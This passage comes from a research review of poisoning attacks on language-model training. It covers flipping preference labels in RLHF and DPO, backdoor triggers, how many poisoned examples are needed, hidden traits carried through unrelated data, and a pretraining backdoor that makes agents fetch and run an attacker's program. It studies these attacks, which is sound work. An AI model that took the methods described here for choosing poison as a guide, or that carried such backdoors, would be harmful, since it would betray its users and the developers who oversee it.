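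The attack lengthened the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), while random flips lengthened it to 74. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 percent under the attack and to 13.7 percent under random flips. When Wang and colleagues removed the safety filter, which plays the same role as the effort term in Mei and Zhu's formula, answers grew to 116 tokens, but 16.7 percent of them were harmful.

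They also tried an ordinary word as a trigger, flipping labels only for questions that began with "How". For these questions, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model 70 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for other questions. But the share of harmful answers to the other questions rose from 8.5 to 14.3 percent, so the side effects extended to questions without the trigger.

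*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a more powerful attacker, who runs the platform that a developer uses for training. The platform finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. If it reverses all of them, the dataset has no unaltered labels on that topic to counteract the attack, even though the poison rate for the whole dataset may be small.

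### Promoting a single response

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the smallest poison rate in this line of work. The attacker flips labels to make the reward model rank a particular response above or below the others. The hardest case was promoting the response that the clean reward model scored lowest. On a dataset of 30,000 safety comparisons, flipping 0.3 percent of the labels, or around 90, succeeded completely in this case against a reward model based on LLaMA-7B.

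Wu and colleagues attribute the result largely to repetition in the dataset. The same responses appear in many pairs, so the attacker can flip comparisons that involve the target or something nearly identical. The 0.3 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to other datasets and broader goals. They also ran the language model experiment only once.

The effect largely survived the second phase of RLHF. The poisoned model picked one randomly chosen target 93 percent of the time at a poison rate of 1 percent and 99 percent at a rate of 5 percent, while the clean model picked it less than 1 percent of the time.

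Whether a real attacker could poison 5 percent of a dataset depends on how many people label it. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in the dataset they drew on. Four dishonest annotators could therefore have poisoned nearly 6 percent of it.

Wu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a simple ranking by distance. To promote a response, the attacker flips the pairs whose losing response is most similar to it. They also developed a gradient-based method that estimates how each label affects the trained model. It uses the same kind of derivative as Mei and Zhu's attacks. That calculation was too large for the language model, so they compared the two methods on smaller tasks.

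On simulated robots, the gradient-based method was better than distance ranking when the attacker could flip many labels, but the two were similar at poison rates of 1 to 5 percent. On video games, neither had a clear advantage in promoting a target. On product recommendations, distance ranking was much better against a neural network, while the gradient-based method was slightly better against a linear reward model. An attacker may therefore lose little by using distance ranking, which requires no knowledge of the model.

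The linear reward model was also harder to poison. The attack had to flip 10 percent of the labels to succeed every time, compared with 5 percent for the neural network. This fits Kusaka and colleagues' warning that a model that learns its own features may need less poison than the fixed-feature theory suggests, although the result comes from only one task.

### Does choosing the comparisons help?

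In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO, using the same Anthropic data. They trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Their attacker first trains a copy of the model on the clean data and measures the margin by which the copy favors the annotators' choice in each pair. The attacker then adds the trigger to the pairs with the largest margins and flips their labels.

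This ranking follows from Mei and Zhu's greedy method for label flips, where the gain is the target reward of the rejected response l minus that of the preferred response w. An attacker who wants to reverse the clean reward r has the target reward −r, so the gain is

−r(x, l) − (−r(x, w)) = r(x, w) − r(x, l),

which is the margin. If the attacker's target reward is simply the length of the answer, the gain is the difference in length, which RankPoison uses. The studies therefore test versions of the same rule, even though their goals differ.

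Rando and Tramèr also tried choosing pairs by margin, as did Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *SAFER*. Shi and colleagues flipped some of the labels in a set of about 102,000 safety comparisons, without using a trigger, and trained reward models based on small Llama 3.2 models. They compared the margin rule with their own ranking, which uses 32 safety-related features they found inside a clean reward model.

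| Study and poison rate | Measure | Random poison | Chosen poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 0.5% | Agreement with annotators under the trigger (lower means a stronger attack) | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| Rando and Tramèr, 3% | Same | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 5% | Answers longer than the clean model's | 57% | 73% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 0.5%, Llama 2 | Harmfulness under the trigger, rated from 1 to 5 by GPT-4 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
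| Shi and colleagues, 5%, smaller model | Safety score (lower means a stronger attack) | 92.8 | 77.7 by margin, 71.8 by features |

Choosing which comparisons to poison usually helped the attacker, sometimes a lot, but the advantage depended on the poison rate. In Rando and Tramèr's test, poisoning chosen comparisons worked worse than poisoning random ones at a rate of 0.5 percent, better at 3 percent and about the same at 5 percent. RankPoison had no advantage over random flips at 1 percent. At 5 percent, its advantage over unrestricted random flips may be larger than the table suggests, because the random flips in the test were also limited to pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer.

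The clearest result comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that randomly flipping 5 percent of preference labels left the reward model's safety score close to the 92.3 it had with clean data. Flips chosen by margin lowered the safety score considerably, but they also cut the score on ordinary chat from 89 to 58, which a developer would probably notice. Flips chosen by features lowered the safety score further without reducing the chat score. Shi and colleagues measured only the reward models, so it is unclear how much of this damage would reach a language model.

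Flipping labels at random may be inefficient because many of these comparisons are between nearly equivalent answers. Even a reward model trained on clean labels fails to predict the annotators' choice on about a quarter of the Anthropic pairs. Flipping the label on a nearly equivalent pair gains the attacker almost nothing, and the margin rule avoids such pairs.

For Llama 2, Pathmanathan and colleagues' 212 selected pairs produced about the same GPT-4 rating as random poison at 4 percent. But when they scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data, all three models required selected poison at about 1 percent to match random poison at 4 percent. Selecting the pairs therefore reduced the amount of poison needed by a factor of roughly four to eight.

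Ranking pairs by gradient direction worked better than choosing them at random but worse than the margin rule. Spreading the chosen pairs across topics made no consistent difference. These experiments support the teaching model's prediction that some examples are far more useful to an attacker than others, but none identified the smallest set that would work.

The margin rule also requires a good guess about the victim's model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top-ranked pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. RankPoison depends less on this, since anyone can measure the length of an answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced the clean reward model in their safety filter with a public moderation model, the attack worked about as well.

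The trigger matters even more than the choice of pairs. In attacks without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25 percent of the labels, chosen by margin, to match the effect of flipping 50 percent at random. This fits the expectation that clean data do little to weaken a backdoor.

### The same poison in different models

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes an attacker who injects new comparisons to make a model mention a particular person, company or other subject favorably or unfavorably. The attacker asks a language model for a reply that resembles the preferred one but includes the desired mention. Such poison may be hard for a reviewer to recognize because the reply can otherwise be good.

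Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, used a similar attack to compare 22 models trained with DPO. They edited preferred answers in 3 percent of a dataset to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a short, ordinary question to the prompts as a trigger. They measured how much more often each model mentioned the subject when the trigger was present.

The increase varied widely between models, and the subject could matter as much as the model. Averaged over the four subjects, the increase was less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it was 4 points for Tesla and 96 for Trump.

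Larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Llama 2 series, it was 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 at 13 billion. When the trigger was absent, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

The poison rate needed to corrupt a language model therefore varies. This resembles Goldman and Kearns's result that some concepts are much harder to teach than others, though Fu and colleagues do not explain why Tesla was so much harder than Trump for the same model. The low scores also do not show that a model is safe, because this attack did not involve searching for the most effective comparisons to poison.

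Fu and colleagues also found that the backdoor can respond to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so a defender who blocked the exact trigger might leave related ones working. When they varied the poison rate, they found a log-linear relationship between it and the strength of the attack, meaning a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples, because testing that requires varying the amount of clean data as well.

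### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning than RLHF with PPO, because their backdoor required poisoning only 0.5 percent of the data for DPO but at least 4 percent for PPO. Nika and colleagues prove that DPO resists poisoning better than RLHF when the target policy is far from the reference policy. The experiment and the theorem measure different things, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, and neither comparison is clear-cut.

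The 0.5 percent figure is for poison chosen with the help of a clean copy of the model, while the 4 percent figure is for random poison. DPO also needed 4 to 5 percent when the poison was random. Pathmanathan and colleagues got similar results from both methods when they trained on data with 10 percent random poison.

Their remaining claim is that choosing which comparisons to poison helps against DPO but not against RLHF. They base this on Rando and Tramèr's results, which were mixed. Shi and colleagues later found that the margin rule works well against reward models, and RankPoison beat random flips after the full RLHF process. A proper test would run both methods on the same chosen comparisons.

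Nika and colleagues' attacker also has a much more demanding goal. The trained policy must be close to the target policy for every prompt, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the average harmfulness of answers to 200 prompts with the trigger. An attack can do well on this measure without matching any target policy. In the earlier politeness example, the attacker needed 374 comparisons to produce an exact weight but only 32 to change the ranking.

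The experimental result is also compatible with the theorem's lower bound. Suppose the attack amounts to adding 212 comparisons to the remaining 42,325 clean ones. With λ = 1, the bound would rule this out only if the target's parameters were more than about 109 units from those of the reference policy. The bound does not rule out any attack on the usual DPO loss, which Pathmanathan and colleagues used.

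The theorem also differs in assuming fixed, linear features. Under this assumption, a feature that records only whether the trigger is present cannot affect a comparison, because both responses have the same prompt and the feature cancels. A backdoor is possible only if some feature combines the trigger with a property of the response, such as "harmful and the trigger is present". If the clean data never involve this feature, a few poisoned comparisons may be enough to create the backdoor.

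A language model may have to learn such a combination during training. Until then, it probably treats a prompt with the trigger much like any other prompt, and the clean comparisons still work against the attack. This could explain why 212 random comparisons had almost no effect on any of Pathmanathan and colleagues' models, even though no clean comparison contained the trigger.

The most important difference is probably in the second phase of RLHF. Nika and colleagues assume that RLHF finds the best policy for the learned reward, even if the reference policy was very unlikely to produce the rewarded answers. In practice, PPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes.

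Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 1,000, and the poisoned reward model scores harmful answers one point higher than safe ones. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the probability of a harmful answer to 96 percent. But if PPO makes one pass through 212 triggered prompts and samples one answer to each, the model has only a 19 percent chance of writing even one harmful answer and receiving the higher reward. With 2,127 prompts, or 5 percent of the dataset, the chance is 88 percent.

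This obstacle doesn't arise in DPO, because DPO trains directly on the harmful answers in the dataset. The theorem therefore omits something that may protect RLHF from backdoors in practice. But the protection is limited, since Wu and colleagues' attack on a single response survived the second phase at a poison rate of only 1 percent.

On this evidence, DPO is probably easier to backdoor for an attacker who can train a close copy of the model, but an attacker who must poison at random may find little difference. The experiments did not test the theorem's claim that DPO with an added penalty is safer against an attacker who wants to replace the whole policy, so that claim could still be right.

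Theory and experiments both support staying close to the reference policy as a defense against poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO became more vulnerable when they lowered β, which lets the model move further from that policy. However, raising β also limits how much the model can learn from honest comparisons.

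## Experiments with poisoned demonstrations and backdoors in fine-tuning data

The experiments on preference data did not establish whether an attacker has to poison a certain fraction of the data or a fixed number of examples. If an attack takes 0.1 percent of the data, a dataset ten times as large requires ten times as much poison. If it takes 250 examples, the attacker needs no more poison for the larger dataset, and the poison is harder to find there.

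Several groups have varied the amount of clean data, both in demonstrations and in ordinary pretraining text. They found that the number of poisoned examples usually matters far more than their share of the data, but that the same poison can succeed or fail depending on what the clean data contain.

### A hundred examples in instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked models trained on many tasks written as instructions with answers. The attacker wanted the model to classify any text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. The training data were about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, plus 100 negative texts containing the phrase but labeled "positive". A model with 3 billion parameters then misclassified 92.8 percent of negative texts containing the phrase, on 13 tasks it had not trained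 on. It misclassified 55.6 percent when the attacker could use only correctly labeled texts.

To choose the texts, Wan and colleagues treated the model as a linear classifier that counts words. If a text contains the phrase x times and has a positivity score of s, training on it with a positive label raises the phrase's weight in proportion to x/(1 + e^s). The effect of a comparison on a linear reward has the same form. The attacker should therefore prefer texts that repeat the phrase and that the model scores as very negative. This rule beat random choice on tasks about toxic language, by 70.7 to 37.7 percent, but lost on tasks about sentiment, by 69.2 to 83.8 percent.

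The results depended on the number of passes through the data and the number of tasks poisoned, as well as the number of poisoned examples. The attack on the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded only 21.4 percent of the time after two passes, compared with 92.8 percent after ten. A second attack was meant to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. With 756 poisoned examples in two of the training tasks, the phrase lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so they could not tell whether the attacker needed a fixed number of poisoned examples (100) or a fixed share of the dataset (2 percent).

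### A nearly constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained larger models on more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. Each model's training data also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

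The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. It failed at every size with 100. Anthropic, one of the organizations behind the study, argues that earlier research unrealistically gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, because for a large model this means more poisoned text than is ever likely to exist.

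The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more clean data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden any weakening of the attack by the extra text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack was about equally effective.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared. The success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The poison rate that the attacker needed therefore fell from at least 5 percent to less than 0.1 percent. With n for the size of the dataset and k for the poison count, the formula that they fitted to these results is

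success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k).

The fitted formula implies that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 percent success rate by only about 17 percent. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit about as well.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. On the dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of 16 reduced the number needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

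### Why the amount of clean data can drop out

These results match the politeness example from the linear theory, where 15 poisoned comparisons were enough if the clean ones never involved the feature. That count stayed fixed only for a learner that sums its losses instead of averaging them, and language models are probably closer to such a learner. They train on small batches, and the update from a batch with one poisoned example is about the same size whether the full dataset has a thousand examples or a hundred thousand. More clean data mainly adds updates from other batches. If those batches never contain the trigger, they may do little to change the response to it, although the experiment that put the poison at the start shows they have some effect.

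The theory also allows for the possibility that the content of the clean data matters. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, the dataset had a clean one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, so the model always had examples that showed what difference the trigger made. The experiment did not test what would happen without these clean examples.

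### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The best evidence on that question builds on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The lists never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes began to name cats as its favorite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appears reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small open models. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student have to start from the same model, but this may not limit every attack of this kind. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, by draganover, Dur and colleagues, describes a poisoning attack that works across model families.

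### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, added a trigger to this method. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user named Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

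Clarke and colleagues then added 20 clean examples for every poisoned one. These were 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users, without the German instruction. Adding them created a backdoor. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, but never when it mentioned another name or no name.

Longer training does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as were used for the mixture, still produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced a German rate of at most 4 percent. The effect did depend on the names. When Clarke and colleagues removed them from all the examples, the rate was zero in every setting they tried.

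They also kept the size of the dataset at 30,000 and varied the share of poisoned lists. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned. It was zero both when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned, so an attacker who poisoned every list would have defeated the attack. A second set of runs peaked at 46 percent with a slightly larger poisoned share, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

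The effect also appeared outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a user named Michael asking for a bird species and receiving an outdated name from an 1838 book. Earlier work had found that training on such answers can make a model behave as if it were in the 19th century. In the clean examples, other users received current names. Adding 20,000 clean examples to 600 poisoned ones made Qwen3-8B adopt the 19th-century persona far more often when Michael asked about other subjects. However, the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 of a second model's answers that the judge had counted as successes and found a coherent persona in only about 56 percent.

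A third experiment used a harmful trait and a trigger that developers might create themselves. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed explicitly requesting an unwanted behavior in the training prompts, which makes the model less likely to learn that behavior. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, where the assistant exploits a task's scoring instead of doing the task well. These examples came with a prompt asking the model only to pass the grading script. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

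Every version of this dataset had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, the model gave few harmful answers to unrelated questions, even under the special prompt. When 194 were poisoned and the rest clean, it gave more than twice as many under that prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed about the same as before training.

The last experiment trained a small network, not a language model, to classify handwritten digits. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. Clarke and colleagues tested whether the patch would also make the network classify 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although these digits were always labeled correctly in training. It rarely did so until they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4.

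| Poisoned data | Behavior measured with the trigger present | Without clean data of the same kind | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names | Answers with a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a patch | Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

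The poison usually worked only when the clean data resembled it. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the student gave no German answers. The same kind of replacement also eliminated the effect in the bird experiment. In the reward-hacking experiment, the rate of harmful answers rose slightly, to 9.7 percent, when the clean data was one set of general instructions, but it did not rise with a set of math problems.

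### Attributing the trait to the task or the trigger

In the digit experiment, a network trained without the clean digits classified 83.5 percent of the digits 0 to 4 as sevens even when they had no patch. It had learned that these digits are sevens, which fits the poisoned examples perfectly without using the patch. With the clean digits included, only the patch could explain the wrong labels. The network then learned to label patched digits as sevens and applied this rule to other digits as well.

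Clarke and colleagues describe the same process with ridge regression. Each poisoned example has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger, and it shows the trait in full. Each clean example has the task but neither the trigger nor the trait. Let u be the part of the trait that the learner attributes to the task, and v the part that it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the learner minimizes

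n_p(1 − u − v)² + q n_c u² + au² + cv².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples and the second the error on the clean ones. q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The last two terms are penalties, c on the trigger and a on the task. c is much larger than a because a name is a small part of the input and needs a large weight to have any influence.

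At the minimum, the forces on u and v balance:

n_p(1 − u − v) = (a + q n_c)u = cv.

Solving for v gives

v = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

An ordinary chat prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so v is the share of the trait that the model shows in response to such a prompt.

Clarke and colleagues give an example with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, v is 3 percent, and the learner attributes nearly all of the trait to the task. With 100,000 poisoned examples, v is still 3 percent, because more poison does not help distinguish the two features. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 to the original 5,000 raises v to 76 percent. The clean examples make the task a worse explanation for the trait, but they do not weaken the trigger as an explanation because they never contain it.

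Once there are plenty of clean examples, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs no longer depends on the amount of clean data, as in the politeness example, but only on the penalty. For v to be one half, the attacker needs about 1,500 poisoned examples, whether there are 100,000 clean examples or a million.

The earlier proofs let the attacker create comparisons with any combination of features, but real examples come with a task. If the attacker here could write examples that contained the trigger without the task, 5,000 of them would give a v of 77 percent with no clean data. Since the attacker can't, it depends on the clean data to separate the trigger from the task. Similarly, a teacher needs both a negative and a positive example to fix a cutoff, and here the poisoned lists are only half of the teaching set, with honest contributors supplying the rest.

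The regression explains the rise and fall at a fixed dataset size, but not the exact shape of the curve. If q is 1, the peak should come when half the data are poisoned. A peak at 30 percent implies a q of about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for clean lists that look almost identical to the poisoned ones.

Other results contradict the regression more directly. It implies that poison alone never works, but Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. The regression also cannot represent the effect of the training algorithm. Gemma never learned the trait from the mixture when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method. Clarke and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

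Clarke and colleagues ran most of their language model experiments with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the underlying effect to this method. Clarke and colleagues also trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b in nine runs. The model learned to answer Michael in German in all nine, so LoRA does not seem to be necessary. The behavior later disappeared in six of them, so LoRA may make the backdoor more durable.

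### Judging data apart from the rest of the dataset

A developer cannot establish that a set of examples is harmless by testing it in isolation. Suppose one contributor supplies the 5,000 poisoned lists and others supply the clean ones. If the developer fine-tunes a separate test model on each contribution, none of the models will produce German, and a person who reads the contributions will find only numbers. The backdoor appears when the developer combines the contributions. The contributors of the clean lists need not know about the attack.

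The number of poisoned examples still matters. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B, 500 produced German answers 18 percent of the time, and 1,500 did so 70 percent of the time. The threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Souly and colleagues' experiment was much lower, at 50 to 90 examples. The models and training methods differed, and it is unsurprising that a model learns to answer in German more easily from German answers than from lists of numbers.

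Clean data can also weaken the attack when the poison count is near the threshold. With 500 poisoned lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 10 and 24 percent in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0 and 2 percent in two runs with 200,000, where most batches contained no poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the attack still worked with up to 400,000 clean ones.

These findings are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose attacks always had clean examples to contrast with the poison. Once there are enough clean examples, adding more makes little difference. The poison count predicts an attack's success much better than the poison rate does, provided the clean data supply this contrast. But a count from one dataset may not apply to another with a different kind of clean data.

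### Backdoors that survive later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives later training. Souly and colleagues did not test this realistically, but in a small experiment, further training on German questions with English answers removed most of the German backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through a complete training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then trained the models on clean data, first with demonstrations, then with preference data using DPO, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This produced agents that turn requests into computer commands. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a program from the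 attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared.

In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could occur naturally in a user's request. Hu and colleagues gave the agent about 1,000 requests and let it try each one 32 times. In their main measure, the attack succeeded on a request if at least one of the 32 attempts contained the malicious command. The attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7 percent of requests by this measure, and about half the time in a single attempt.

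| Model and trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, file path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, file path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, file path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue for the more generous measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a trigger that many users encounter, but the single-attempt rate is a better estimate of the risk to any one request. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8 percent chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one success 44 percent of the time. The actual figure was 10.5 percent, so a few requests account for most of the successes.

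In the table, the file path looks like a far stronger trigger than the rare string, but the two tests used different requests. The file-path requests asked the agent to set something up, sometimes with a remote script, which is close to what the attacker wanted anyway. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded requests to download or install anything. Their tests without a trigger showed almost no malicious commands but included no setup requests with other file paths, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the company's name and how much on the type of request.

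The later training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the file path trigger, the main measure was 92.0 percent after training on the demonstrations, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent at the end of training. This is again probably because clean examples without the trigger do not contradict the backdoor.

The form of the poison mattered much more. Documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, led to the 92.7 percent, while documents that showed an agent following the rule in a conversation led to only 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a fact it can apply in any format, whereas the conversations teach a pattern of response that clean training easily overwrites. As in the ridge regression example, the most direct demonstration of a behavior was not the best poison for it.

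This attack needed far more poison than the one that produced gibberish. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the data takes around 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 percent of the requests. These short documents contained about as many tokens in total as the 250 that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish reliably. The number of documents that is enough for one target is therefore a poor guide to the number that is enough for another. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that small amounts of poison can be enough for agents too, when the attacker poisons the data that directly train the agent.

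Hu and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean text, so we cannot tell from their results whether the agent backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. They trained all three models on the same amount of data, and the larger ones were easier to poison. Wan and colleagues had also found larger models easier to poison with some attacks, but their attack on arbitrary tasks was weaker against the largest model.

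### The cost of a better attack

Most of these attackers did not search for the best poison. Souly and colleagues used random gibberish and ready-made answers. Clarke and colleagues kept any list that had the right format, and Hu and colleagues asked a language model for documents on a wide range of topics. Wan and colleagues ranked their texts, but their rule did worse than random choice on some tasks.

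An optimal attacker would therefore need no more examples than the successful attacks used in the same setting. The attacks with 100 documents and with 400 number lists failed, but better attacks of the same size could still succeed. Choosing data by its estimated influence might reduce the number of examples needed if the attacker has a model similar enough to the target.

Such a search would also have to account for the clean data. An attacker who tested the 5,000 number lists without other data would have discarded them as useless, although they worked 72 percent of the time in the right dataset.

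## Evidence from systems in use

The teacher in the theory knows how the learner trains and sees the whole dataset. People who can write to real preference or demonstration data usually know much less. They include hired annotators, users who rate answers, contributors to public datasets, publishers of open models, and anyone who can influence a model whose output another model learns from. Researchers have shown in experiments that attacks by several of these groups could work. But the malicious models that security researchers found online in autumn 2026 relied on harmful code, not poisoned training data.

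### Hired annotators

An annotator controls some of the labels, and in some projects also writes the prompts, but normally sees only a small part of the dataset. In Wu and colleagues' safety dataset, the 70 annotators handled an average of about 4,700 of the 330,000 items each, or 1.4 percent.

This limits how well one annotator can choose which labels to flip. RankPoison searched a whole dataset for the most useful 5 percent of labels, which would be 16,500 here. If annotators receive their items at random, one annotator handles about 235 of those, and flipping them all gives a poison rate of 0.07 percent. The annotator could flip many more labels, but most of the extra flips would help the attack little and make it easier to notice.

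A few hundred flipped labels might be hard to notice. If a clean reward model disagreed with the annotators on about 27 percent of pairs, as in Anthropic's data, an honest annotator would disagree with it about 1,270 times. A dishonest one who flipped 235 well-chosen labels would disagree about 1,500 times. Whether that difference stands out depends on how much honest annotators differ from one another.

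### Ratings by ordinary users

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, note that companies often train models on ratings from ordinary users as well as paid annotators. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) makes the same point about human feedback datasets in general. Users choose the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer, so it might seem that users can't teach a model anything it wouldn't already say.

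Hillel and colleagues get around this by asking the model to pick at random between a true answer and a false one. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, the attacker can upvote it in only a fraction p of attempts. Each upvote at first raises the false answer's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, so it has less effect when the model already favors that answer. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and about 25 times smaller when p is 1 percent. In tests of such prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer 43 percent of the time.

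Hillel and colleagues simulated the training without using any company's live feedback system. They put together 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, and used them to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. Their main training method, KTO, is similar to DPO but learns from single up or down votes instead of paired comparisons.

Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5 percent of two-choice questions. Afterward it did so in 51 percent, or in 65 percent if the attacker's prompts had also included the question. The test questions did not contain the attacker's instructions, so the change would affect other users too. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

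The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model gave almost no false answers about the animal, and in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, only 16 percent of answers were false. Insecure code was easier to teach, and with 200 poisoned ratings, 60 percent of the model's programs did not verify the identity of the server they contacted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact, which fits the results of the computed attacks. They also call the effect under DPO comparable, but their figures are far lower, at 11 percent for two-choice questions and 5 percent for open ones.

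The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 clean ones, the model chose false financial news in 73 percent of two-choice questions, up from 34 percent before the attack. Hillel and colleagues think the share matters less because most clean ratings have nothing to do with the attacker's topic and so don't counteract the poisoned ones, as in the politeness example.

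One person could easily cast 100 votes. But a company may discard suspicious ratings, limit how many it uses from each account or train on only a small sample. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate such safeguards. The attacker also doesn't know the training method or what other users are submitting. Unlike the annotator, though, a user can question the live model after each update and adjust the attack, which is a limited version of what an adaptive attacker does.

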